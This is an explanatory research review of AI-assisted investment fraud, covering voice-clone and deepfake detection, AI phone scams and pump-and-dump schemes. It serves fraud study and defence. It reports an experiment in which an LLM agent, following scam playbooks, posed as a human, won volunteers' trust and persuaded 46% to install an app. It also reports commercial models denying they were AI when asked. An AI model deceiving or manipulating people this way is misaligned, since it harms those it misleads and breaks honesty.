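Besides interviewing scam workers, Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chat agent could build trust as well as a person. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human. One partner was a member of university staff, and the other was an agent built on two commercial LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed a friendly,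 non-romantic plan that the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks.

At the end, the volunteers rated each partner on three established questionnaires, which covered how reliable and emotionally trustworthy the partner seemed, how much the volunteer trusted them as an online contact, and how connected the volunteer felt in conversation. The researchers averaged the results into an overall trust score and compared each volunteer's scores for the two partners.

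Volunteers gave the LLM partner higher trust scores overall (p = 0.007). Its advantage was clearest for emotional trust and connection. It also scored higher on reliability and online trust, but those differences could be due to chance.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake trading platform. The LLM partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partner persuaded 18%.

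With 22 volunteers, those percentages mean that ten people obeyed the LLM and four obeyed the human. The strength of the evidence depends on how many obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the LLM, chance would produce such a gap about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be about 18%. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity tool, and their reasons differed too. Some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity tool.

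The human partners were not professional fraudsters and had only six hours of training. The researchers acknowledge that real scam workers, with months of practice and bosses who punish failure, would probably do better. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM partner, which suggests that they found it more engaging. An experienced scammer might have received a larger share of the messages than the human partners did.

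The sample was small and came mostly from one university's community. Of the 32 people who started, ten withdrew, citing lack of time or interest. If people who found the chats odd were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have been more trusting than average. The researchers argue that their volunteers were probably better with technology than typical victims, so the real danger could be greater. But the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the study skipped the start of a scam, when many targets stop replying. Neither partner asked for money or claimed a licence or an official post, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would pay a false adviser.

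When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since several volunteers had noticed oddities during the week and explained them away. The volunteers could also compare two partners, which a real target usually can't do. Still, the result suggests that the agent left clues that people might use if prompted to look.

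Asking the chat partner whether it was an AI would not have helped. AI developers try to make their models disclose that they are AI when a user sincerely asks, but in this study that safeguard failed for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, a denial is not good evidence that a club's "assistant" is human.

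### Telling a clone from the real speaker

In voice experiments, listeners either compare two recordings or judge a single one. The comparison task resembles the situation of an investor who knows their adviser's voice and gets an unexpected call.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. About 300 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener mistook them for the same person 11% of the time.

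In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners, 100 American public figures and a different cloning service. Listeners accepted the clone as the same speaker in 59% of responses, a much lower rate than Barrington and colleagues found. But they accepted a second genuine recording of the same speaker only 69% of the time, and they said "same" for 26% of pairs with two different real speakers. The rate for clones was therefore about three-quarters of the way from the rate for different speakers to the rate for genuine recordings. The genuine recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, so the speaker's mood and microphone could vary. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one project, which probably made matching easier.

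In other studies, listeners hear one clip and judge whether the voice is real. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected answers from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with speech from 138 synthetic voice systems. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested clones of 40 speakers on 50 listeners and repeated the test on 50 more.

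| Study | Listeners | Fakes identified as fake | Real voices accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, repeat | 50 | 30% | 72% |

Both columns matter, because a listener who called every voice fake would catch every clone. Averaging the two columns gives 64% to 68% for the larger studies and 51% to 52% for Lavan and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all their recordings, which took away some of the clues. Müller and Choong's game included older, cruder systems. Their players caught only 61% of fakes made with commercial systems, which a fraudster can easily buy.

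Listeners also reject many genuine voices. Müller and Choong's players caught fakes about as well as players of a 2021 version of the same game, but they accepted 64% of real voices, down from 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust real speech more. However, the players chose to take part in a game about fakes, and the newer version used a different mix of recordings.

Lavan and colleagues found that the fakes in a test also affect whether listeners believe real voices. Listeners judged a set of real voices to be real 81% of the time when the fakes were generic AI voices, which are easier to spot, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were clones. A fall in trust like the one Müller and Choong found could therefore come partly from better fakes in the test, rather than from a lasting change in how people hear real speech.

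Only one of the listening studies used scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the opening seconds of fraudulent calls, including false bank and tax calls, spoken by generic AI voices or by people. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most labelled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI. The human speakers read from scripts with the "ums" written in, which may have made them sound artificial, so the listeners' mistakes are a poor guide to how people would judge a practised fraudster.

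Distraction may impair people's ability to detect cloned voices less than one would expect. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and found no general loss of accuracy. However, a memory task is much less stressful than hearing a caller say that the SEC has frozen your savings.

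### Voices over the phone and voices of strangers

Nearly all of this research used clean audio played through a computer or phone browser. Phone calls carry a narrower range of frequencies, especially on older networks. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes a test for detection software that has two telephone versions. One imitates landlines and older mobile networks and keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, while the other imitates 4G and 5G calls and keeps those between 50 and 7,000. The first removes more of the fine detail that could give a clone away. In an older experiment, listeners became worse at spotting synthetic speech when researchers halved the bandwidth to about that of a phone line. The effect may be smaller for recent clones because they contain fewer flaws to hide.

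In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Listeners who knew the speaker rated the clone about as trustworthy and competent as the real recording, or less so. Strangers tended to rate the clone higher. The researchers suggest that cloning software smooths out accents and quirks, which brings a voice closer to what listeners generally prefer.

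However, knowing the speaker does not reliably protect listeners. Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies, of which five found accuracy between 60% and 80% and several found lower accuracy. In one of them, by Barnekow and colleagues, participants heard a cloned voice of a professor they knew and identified it as a clone only 37% of the time.

Most people targeted by a fake official have never heard the real one speak, so they are in the same position as the strangers who tended to rate the clones higher. For them, the voice only has to sound human and suit the role.

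Fraudsters might be able to use a generic AI voice instead of cloning a real person's. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate voices before telling them that some were synthetic. Generic AI voices averaged 58 for dominance on a scale from 0 to 100, and real voices averaged 40. The generic voices also scored slightly higher for trustworthiness. A dominant voice could suit someone posing as an investigator, but the experiment did not test whether listeners would obey it. Once listeners knew that some voices were synthetic, they found the generic ones easier to recognise as fake than the cloned ones.

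Suspicion of real voices could also cause harm. If a regulator or bank phones a victim during a fraud, the victim may suspect that the voice is fake. The club's "professor" may already have warned the victim about such calls.

### Faces and video

People are even worse at recognising synthetic faces in still pictures. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling whether a portrait was AI-generated, and Lavan and colleagues cite several in which people judged AI faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. An AI-made portrait on a fake staff badge is therefore unlikely to arouse suspicion.

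Results for video vary more. In some studies, people did only slightly better than chance at spotting fakes in clips of someone talking. In another, they correctly sorted real and fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. Viewers usually know the politician and can judge whether the words sound like them. Investors could do the same with a deepfake of a famous fund manager who promises to triple their money, but not with one of an unknown official who says plausible things. Diel and colleagues (2024), cited by Müller and Choong, found an average accuracy of 55.5% across 56 studies of all kinds of deepfakes.

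### What people do when an AI caller asks for something

Spotting a fake is a different skill from refusing a request. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Six AI voice systems and, for comparison, human callers made the calls. Across five scams, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply.

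The story mattered more than the kind of voice, and the best AI voices did about as well as the human callers. Fake calls about a credit card or an email account persuaded few people. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for a fake police call about a grandmother as for the credit card call. The most successful call used a cloned voice to play a sister in distress, and 36% of participants complied. The voice was not that of the participant's own sister, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of recognising someone. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the participant thought the caller was human.

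The results suggest that using an institution's name is not enough to make a cold call succeed, though none of the five callers posed as a financial regulator. A fake official who calls someone desperate to recover lost savings has a much more convincing story. The results also come from a survey question, and people may behave differently on a live call.

Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a phone caller that ran without a human operator. According to Bhatti and colleagues' summary, it extracted sensitive information from participants at substantial rates in controlled experiments. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes calls to people in the cloned voice of a relative or friend that appeared to come from that person's own number. The calls were highly persuasive, but only seven pairs took part. Participants saw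 no quick defence other than agreeing on a secret codeword in advance. An investor could also agree on a codeword with a real adviser.

The caller's number may have mattered as much as the voice. Before convincing voice clones were widely available, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* described ten experiments in which researchers made simulated scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them. Spoofing the caller ID, which requires no AI, significantly increased the number of people who gave away their Social Security number.

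*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* tested how older Americans respond to a false official, without using AI. Participants received letters, emails and phone calls from an invented agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. Live human agents asked them to confirm personal details because of supposed unusual activity on their files. Researchers could adapt this design to measure the effect of AI by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI caller, with the same script and invented agency. A third group could receive the same request from a caller who claimed no official role, to measure the effect of the false authority.

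### Reach, cost and persuasion

Participants in both the chat and voice experiments had agreed to take part, so the results don't show how many strangers a fraudster could reach or keep talking.

The voice research is clearer about cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a phone scammer at US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would cost about $16,000, and a single line would have to call nonstop for 226 to 655 days to recover that. A hundred lines that each earned as much would recover it in two to seven days, so most of the benefit depends on running many lines at once.

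US wages are a poor guide to a scam compound's labour costs. If a coerced worker costs $20 a day, the invented figure used earlier, and works twelve hours, that is about $1.70 an hour. At that rate, a compound might gain little by switching to AI callers, which fits the insiders' account that forced labour was still cheaper than AI. Independent fraudsters in rich countries would gain much more, because AI could make calls profitable that would otherwise cost them too much.

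AI was more persuasive than humans in the chat experiment and about as persuasive in the voice research. The chat experiment involved only a few people and inexperienced opponents, but it measured what volunteers actually did, whereas Heiding and colleagues asked a far larger sample what they would do. They conclude that the main risk at present comes from cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion.

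That conclusion applies better to cheap calls seeking small sums than to investment fraud, where each payer can lose far more. Americans who reported investment fraud to the FBI in 2025 lost $118,500 on average. With losses that size, an agent that won one more or one fewer payer per thousand targets would change the fraudster's takings by $118.50 per target, far more than the $5 of a worker's time assumed in the earlier example.

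If two in 1,000 targets normally paid, researchers would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect that an AI agent had raised the rate to three in 1,000. No experiment so far could detect a difference that small, but a large scam operation routinely contacts enough people to run the comparison itself.

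## What research on pump-and-dump schemes shows

A pump-and-dump leaves better evidence than most investment frauds because victims buy real securities on a market. Researchers can see how the price and trading volume changed, and in one German study, what each customer bought and sold. Most of this research predates generative AI, so it shows what fraudsters could earn with human-written messages.

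### How the scheme makes money

Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at about $1 each. Its founders hold 8 million and never sell, so the public can trade only the other 2 million, which are called the float.

Fraudsters buy 1 million shares over several weeks, slowly enough to pay an average of $1. They then recruit 2,000 people into chat groups and persuade each of them to put $5,000 into the stock. Together the members spend $10 million on a stock whose float was worth $2 million at the old price. They compete for the few shares on sale, which pushes the price up, and buy 1.25 million shares at an average of $8. The fraudsters sell them 1 million of those shares, and other shareholders sell the rest.

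fraudsters' profit = 1 million × ($8 − $1) = $7 million

Once the fraudsters have sold, they stop promoting the stock and buying falls sharply. If the price drops to 50 cents, the members' shares are worth $625,000, a loss of almost $9.4 million.

The scheme depends on a small float. If investors normally traded $1 billion of a company's shares every day, an extra $10 million of buying would hardly affect the price. A small float also makes it hard for the fraudsters to sell their shares, so they need victims to buy while they sell. Selling 1 million shares would make the price collapse if nobody else was buying.

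Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2017) note in *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* that promoters often control most of a company's shares before they start promoting it. They can then trade among themselves, a practice called wash trading, so that outsiders see a rising price and an active market.

Pump-and-dump fraudsters receive their victims' money through ordinary market trades, so unlike the people behind the Morocoin platforms, they don't need a fake exchange or an invented balance. They do need to give thousands of strangers a reason to buy the same obscure stock at about the same time. A recommendation from a licensed adviser with a good record would be convincing, so they usually fake one.

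### What spam emails did to share prices

Twenty years ago, promoters found buyers through unsolicited email. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) searched 1.8 million spam messages for stock promotions and compared the promotions with trading records from January 2004 to July 2005. They found more than 500 promoted stocks, all on Pink Sheets, a quotation system with no listing standards that served small companies. The stocks' average price was 67 cents.

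The emails increased trading. On days when spammers promoted a stock, a promoted stock was the most heavily traded in the sample 70% of the time, compared with 4% for a stock from the same group on days without spam.

Prices rose before the heaviest day of spam and fell afterwards. In the half of campaigns with the most concentrated spam, buying the day before the campaign and selling on its heaviest day would have gained 4.3% on average, before trading costs. Buying on the heaviest day and selling two days after the spam stopped would have lost about 5.4%. Frieder and Zittrain could not see who was trading, so they estimated the spammers' profit based on when spammers would sensibly have bought and sold.

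Frieder and Zittrain tested whether promoted stocks fell simply because they had just risen, by comparing them with small Nasdaq stocks that had recently risen by a similar amount. The promoted stocks did significantly worse afterwards, which suggests that the promotion and the spammers' selling caused much of the fall.

Böhme and Holz (2006), in *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets*, also found that more spam was associated with more trading. They studied 111 stocks between November 2004 and February 2006, according to Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009). The email specialist John Levine summarised their price figures in *Does pump and dump spam work?* (2006). Adjusted for normal market movements, the average stock price rose 1.7% on the day of the spam, then fell by a total of about 2% over the next four days.

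Very few people had to respond for the emails to work. The most heavily promoted stock in Frieder and Zittrain's sample, China World Trade Corp., had $36,842 of trading on its busiest day of spam. Assuming each buyer spent $100 and the spammer sent 10 million emails, about 36 recipients per million bought the stock.

Many of the emails stated in small print that the sender was being paid and expected to sell the stock. Some buyers presumably didn't read this or didn't care. Others may have thought the tip was worthless but hoped to sell to someone more gullible. Market prices can't show which group was larger.

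### Who buys and how much they lose

Leuz and colleagues studied trading records from 113,000 randomly chosen customers of a German online bank. They matched the records to 470 pump-and-dump promotions between 2002 and 2015, which they collected from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, and from investment websites and forums.

The researchers counted customers as participants if they bought the promoted stock within 60 days of the start of the campaign. They could not tell whether these customers had seen the promotion, so some purchases may have been coincidences. But the number of buyers jumped when the campaigns began, and it did not jump for other stocks whose prices had been rising in the same way.

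Nearly 8% of the customers (8,584 people) took part in at least one pump-and-dump scheme. They put an average of €6,449 into each promoted stock, about 11% of their portfolio. The average purchase lost 25%, or 28% compared with the German market as a whole. About 29% of purchases made money, mostly because some people bought early and sold quickly.

The average loss per person in each scheme was €1,234. Assuming that customers of other online banks behaved similarly, Leuz and colleagues estimated that an average scheme cost German investors at least €1.45 million. The estimate excludes people who traded through traditional banks, which held 90% of accounts, and victims in other countries.

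Not everyone who lost money had been deceived. Day traders and other very short-term traders accounted for about 20% of participants and 30% of purchases. They bought larger amounts, sold sooner and did better than other participants, but still lost money on average. Leuz and colleagues think many of them were gambling. Conservative investors, who had traded fewer than three times in the previous six months, were less likely to take part. They made up 29% of participants but 56% of a comparison group of other active investors. Those who did take part were probably more likely to have believed the promotion.

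BaFin issued public warnings during 21 of the schemes. After a warning, about 25% fewer customers bought the stock. Almost all of that drop came from ordinary investors, while frequent traders hardly changed their behaviour. A warning that a stock is being manipulated may not deter someone who already suspects it and hopes to get out first.

The results also help explain why investment clubs give members a few winning tips. Customers who did better in their first promoted stock were more likely to buy a second, and to buy it sooner. The harm could also continue after people lost money. Ordinary investors who had taken part in a scheme were 19% more likely than similar investors to sell all their holdings or close their accounts, and those who remained in the market put less money into large companies and mutual funds. They seem to have withdrawn from the stock market in general, including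 its safer parts.

### Whether better messages attract more buyers

Leuz and colleagues also graded the promotional messages they could find from 0 to 3, according to how professional the text was and whether it cited specific financial data. More sophisticated messages attracted more buyers. Leuz and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Nelson and colleagues, which found that stock spam affected the market more when it included information that looked credible.

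These findings suggest that AI could increase losses by making sales pitches look professional. But promoters who paid for good writing may also have paid for longer mailing lists, and the grades can't separate the effects of the two. The Ontario trial avoided this problem by assigning posts at random, and participants put 22% more money into polished scams. The trial used simulated money, but the German study used real purchases, so together they make a stronger case than either alone.

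### Cryptocurrency schemes in chat groups

Cryptocurrencies gave promoters hundreds of thinly traded, lightly regulated assets. In *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (2018), Xu and Livshits traced 412 schemes that organisers ran through channels on the messaging app Telegram between June 2018 and February 2019.

The organisers announced the exchange and the exact time of a scheme days in advance but kept the name of the coin secret. At the appointed time they posted the name, usually in an image that was hard for software to read, and told members to buy at once, hold for a few minutes and tell outsiders the price was rising. The organisers knew the name beforehand, so they could buy first.

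One scheme in November 2018 used a dormant coin made for fans of the football club Borussia Dortmund. The price tripled and peaked after 18 seconds. One channel posted the coin's name about 19 seconds after the fastest channel, so anyone relying on it missed the peak. After three and a half minutes, the price was lower than before the scheme. The largest channel had more than 12,000 members, but the event involved only 322 trades.

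Xu and Livshits estimated that organisers made about $1.1 million from 348 schemes, or about $3,200 per scheme. They assumed that organisers bought just before the announcement and sold everything as the price rose. Since they couldn't identify individual traders, the true profit could be higher or lower.

For *The Doge of Wall Street* (2021), La Morgia, Mei and colleagues joined more than 100 groups and followed about 900 schemes between July 2017 and January 2021. Many groups gave higher-ranking members the coin's name a few seconds early. In one large group, Big Pump Signal, members who had recruited 250 others got the name ten seconds before ordinary members, a big advantage when the price may peak within 20 seconds.

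Groups also spread false endorsements to attract outsiders. One message announced that the investment bank Goldman Sachs would offer a coin called Platinumx. It included an enthusiastic quotation from Lloyd Blankfein as Goldman's chief executive, though it was dated more than three weeks after he had left that job. Another message claimed that Nvidia had invested $50 million in a coin called Gridcoin. Anyone could have typed these messages without using a deepfake.

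Most members of these crypto groups knew they were manipulating the price and hoped outsiders would lose the money. In a club run by someone posing as a licensed adviser, the members are the victims and think they are following professional advice. The profits and losses in the crypto studies are therefore a poor guide to what club members lose, although both schemes rely on the same rise and fall in price.

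### How early trading data can reveal a scheme

Researchers have used trading data in two ways: to predict which coin organisers will choose, and to recognise a scheme that has already started.

Organisers usually buy a coin before they name it, and this can leave traces. Xu and Livshits trained a model to predict which coin would be promoted on one exchange, Cryptopia, using each coin's size, history and trading up to one hour before the announcement. On schemes later than those it was trained on, the model achieved an AUC of more than 0.9, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen promoted coin above a randomly chosen other coin more than 90% of the time.

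That may be less useful in practice than it sounds, because only one of about 296 coins was the target each time. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of the other coins, an error rate invented for illustration, it would flag about 15 of them for every scheme. An investigator could check those 15 and the target, but an exchange could hardly stop trading in all 16.

La Morgia and colleagues built a detector for schemes already under way. It looks for a sudden surge of market orders, which are instructions to buy immediately at whatever price is available. Members of a pump group place these orders because they need to buy quickly.

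| Model | What it identifies | Accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Livshits | The coin organisers are likely to choose | AUC above 0.9 | One hour before they name it |
| Earlier detector, cited by La Morgia and colleagues | A scheme under way | F1 score of 62.7% | 30 minutes after the start |
| La Morgia and colleagues | A scheme under way | F1 score of 94.5% | 25 seconds after the start |

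An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of schemes the detector catches. If both were 94.5%, about one alarm in 18 would be false and the detector would miss about one scheme in 18. The score can't be compared directly with an AUC because the two models perform different tasks.

The Borussia Dortmund coin peaked after 18 seconds, so an alert at 25 seconds would be too late to prevent the rise, though it could still stop outsiders from buying as the price fell.

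Investment clubs that promote listed shares may be harder to catch this way. Their leaders often direct the buying over weeks or months and may tell members what price to pay. Members who follow that instruction would place fixed-price orders, which the detector isn't designed to pick up. Slower schemes give investigators more time, though, and the organisers still have to acquire shares beforehand and sell them at the top. Looking for the early accumulation, as Xu and Livshits did, and the later sales may work better for clubs than looking for a sudden burst of buying. La Morgia and colleagues also adapted their detector to "crowd pumps", such as the rush into Dogecoin in early 2021, when people on Reddit openly encouraged each other to buy. The detector can flag unusual buying, but investigators still have to find out whether anyone lied to cause it.

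More recent research focuses on the people behind the schemes and newer kinds of coin. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) examines coordinated early buyers on pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a coin and a formula raises its price as people buy. Other researchers have developed Perseus, a system for tracing the organisers of crypto schemes. La Morgia, Mei and Sassi have also studied Telegram groups that promote "honeypot" tokens, which people can buy but cannot sell. These studies concern cryptocurrencies, whose public transaction records make buyers easier to trace than on a stock exchange.

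### Investment clubs and small US-listed companies

Since November 2023, FINRA has received complaints alleging millions of dollars in losses to investment clubs that steer members into thinly traded shares. Its October 2024 notice to brokerage firms described deepfakes of Cathie Wood, fake advertisements featuring the investor Bill Ackman and the television commentator Jim Cramer, and a website that used celebrities' voices without permission.

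FINRA's evidence of AI as a tool mostly concerns recruitment, before anyone has bought a share. For the later stages, FINRA and the FBI raised only the possibility that some club members were bots, though FINRA also thought bots might promote the target stock on social media. FINRA's notice included a sales script that ChatGPT wrote on request, which shows that the tool can write such a script but not that a fraudster has used one.

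The evidence about the trading is also indirect. FINRA saw prices rise while victims were buying and accounts that it "presumed" belonged to the fraudsters were selling.

The largest case that Smith described to Congress involved shares in China Liberal Education, a small company listed on Nasdaq. According to his testimony, people in China posed as US investment advisers on social media in 2025, persuaded others to buy the stock with promises of huge returns, and sold their own shares at the peak. The price collapsed, and some investors lost nearly everything. A brokerage firm noticed unusual proceeds and told FINRA, which passed the information to the FBI and the Justice Department. They seized more than $200 million and then indicted seven people. FINRA later found complaints about the fraud from more than 200 people in its own records.

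Smith does not mention AI in his account of the case. Elsewhere in the testimony he says criminals may use deepfakes of well-known financiers to draw people into clubs, but not that anyone did so in this case. He also describes a similar case a few months later, in which the authorities seized $70 million, and does not mention AI there either.

The sums involved have grown greatly. Frieder and Zittrain put the value of a typical spam campaign at less than $100,000, and organisers of crypto schemes in 2018 made perhaps $3,200 each time. The $200 million seized in the China Liberal Education case is more than 100 times the average loss that Leuz and colleagues estimated for a scheme in Germany. This comparison exaggerates the growth in a typical scheme, because seizures and estimated losses measure different things and cases that reach Congress are bound to be unusually large.

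Larger losses have good explanations that don't involve AI. Spammers sent one message to millions of strangers and hoped that a few would spend $100, whereas club leaders talk to members for weeks, tell them how much to buy and appear to hold a licence. A person might risk 11% of a portfolio on an email tip but much more on the advice of a trusted professional. AI could help fraudsters hold those conversations with more people, but the published facts of these cases don't show whether it did.

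### The false SEC announcement of January 2024

Fraudsters have also moved a much larger market with a false official statement and no generative AI. On 9 January 2024, a post on the SEC's X account announced that the regulator had approved funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors had been waiting for. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, or about 2%, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC said that someone had hijacked its account and the announcement was false.

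The hijackers took over the phone number linked to the account, a method called SIM swapping. Eric Council Jr., an Alabama man, printed a fake identity card with a victim's details, took it to a phone shop, and got a new SIM card for the victim's number. Accomplices used the number to get into the account and post the message. Council pleaded guilty, and in May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

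Traders believed the message because it came from the SEC's real account and was plausible. The SEC approved the funds the next day. A deepfake video of an SEC commissioner making the same announcement would have had to spread from another account, and traders could have checked it against the official one.

Bitcoin's market is too large for an ordinary group of promoters to move by buying. The false announcement moved it because thousands of traders reacted to what they thought was official news. Fraudsters can move the price of a small stock far more with a much smaller audience, so they only need a few thousand people to believe in the adviser and don't need to hijack a regulator's account.

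### What carries over to AI-assisted promotion

Buying moves the price of a thinly traded stock whether a person or an AI wrote the message that prompted it, so the basic economics of older pump-and-dump schemes should also apply to AI-assisted ones.

Very few people respond to stock spam, so AI may have a lot of room to raise the response. Smith cites Microsoft's finding that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-generated phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. If AI raised the response to stock promotions by the same factor of 4.5, purchases of China World Trade Corp. on its busiest day would have gone from about $37,000 to about $166,000. This illustration probably overstates the effect, because it takes much less persuasion to get someone to click on a link than to buy a stock.

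The effect would also depend on who the new buyers were. A day trader who knows that a stock is being manipulated won't care whether an AI model wrote the tip. Conservative investors were underrepresented in the German schemes, perhaps because spam emails didn't convince them. A fluent, patient adviser who appears to be licensed might convince them. If AI makes such advisers easy to imitate, the harm could spread to people who ignored the older promotions. No published study of trading records has tested this.

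Fake crowds also predate LLMs. *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) examined 9 million tweets about US stocks and found coordinated accounts that promoted stocks to other users. Those accounts could repeat messages but couldn't hold a convincing conversation. LLM-run "members" of a club could answer a doubtful newcomer's questions, but it is unknown how many more shares the newcomer would buy.

Generative AI may do the most damage to detection. In the Telegram schemes, everyone bought at once because the organisers sent everyone the same message. An LLM could send 2,000 club members separate instructions, with different amounts and times, and reply to each person's questions. Their purchases would still push up the price of a small stock over several weeks, but without a sudden burst for a detector to find. Human assistants could also stagger the orders, but it would take more work. Researchers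 have yet to test their detectors against buying that organisers have deliberately spread out.

FINRA could measure some of these effects because it monitors trading in US shares and receives complaints from club members, some of whom will have saved the advertisement that drew them in. Its analysts could match stocks by float and normal trading volume, then check whether clubs that recruited with deepfake videos attracted more buyers, larger purchases or more people who rarely trade than clubs that used ordinary photographs. As with the Chainalysis figures, comparing the same organisers before and after they started using deepfakes would be fairer wherever analysts could identify them.

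## How well detection tools perform

Trading data can reveal a pump-and-dump only once people have started buying. Tools that examine the advertisement, message, website or phone call could warn people sooner. Some are designed to detect AI-generated content and others to detect fraud, two tasks that are easy to confuse.

Whether material is AI-generated often doesn't show whether it is fraudulent. A perfect deepfake detector would flag a licensed firm's honest AI-made advertisement and miss a certificate forged with an image editor.

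### How detectors look for AI

Developers build most detectors by training a neural network on real and synthetic recordings until it can tell them apart. The network gives each new recording a score, and the user sets the score that triggers an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

According to *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), some video detectors look for faint patterns that AI generators leave in the fine detail of a frame, and others look for unnatural changes between frames. Some newer ones use a model that handles both images and language, and produce a written explanation of why a video looks fake. Voice detectors look for similar traces in the sound.

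Social media platforms compress videos and phone networks cut out part of the sound, which can remove the traces that detectors look for. New generators also leave different traces from those the detectors learned.

### Laboratory scores and material from the internet

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that internet users had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They compared detectors' scores on this material with the same detectors' scores on the data sets their developers had originally used.

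The table shows each detector's AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each open-source figure is the average of three detectors for that medium.

| Medium | Open-source detectors, original test data | Same detectors, internet material | Best commercial tool, internet material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

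Open-source detectors that had been nearly perfect in earlier tests did little better than guessing on material that people had submitted for checking. The best commercial tools, in their December 2024 versions, classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers partly relied on commercial detectors to decide which clips were fake. However, the material was harder than average, since people tend to submit recordings they can't judge themselves.

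Some common features of advertisements make the detectors less accurate. Even after retraining on some of the internet material, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, and image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text. Before retraining, video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces were fake, as when a fraudster inserts a deepfake guest into a genuine news programme. Retraining roughly halved that gap.

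Much of commercial detectors' advantage may come from better training and tuning. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned a simple open-source image detector more carefully and reached 81% accuracy on the same collection.

Detectors also struggle with political deepfakes, which resemble fake celebrity endorsements more than faces generated in a laboratory do. Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Fit for Purpose?*, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos, some fake and some genuine, that people posted between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones.

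The newest test, from November 2026, produced the worst results. Liu and colleagues ran 18 detectors with publicly available code on 10,000 videos, about 70% of which they had generated or edited with AI. To imitate reposting, they re-encoded each video between one and 20 times using the settings of platforms such as TikTok and WhatsApp. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. In a separate test, re-encoding a set of videos five times cut one leading detector's AUC from 0.93 to about 0.5.

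Platforms may find it easier to detect deepfakes in advertisements, because they receive the advertiser's own file before anyone reposts it, although a fraudster could compress the file first. Liu and colleagues also did not test paid tools, and about half of their source footage showed subjects such as crime, disasters and war. Their 15% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many deepfake investment advertisements a platform could catch.

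### Cloned voices over the phone

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight existing voice detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent synthesis systems. They measured each detector's equal error rate, which is the share of fake clips it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine clips. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector's rate was 29%, and four of the eight had rates of 47% or more. Saving the fake clips as MP3 files raised the best detector's rate from 27% to 48%.

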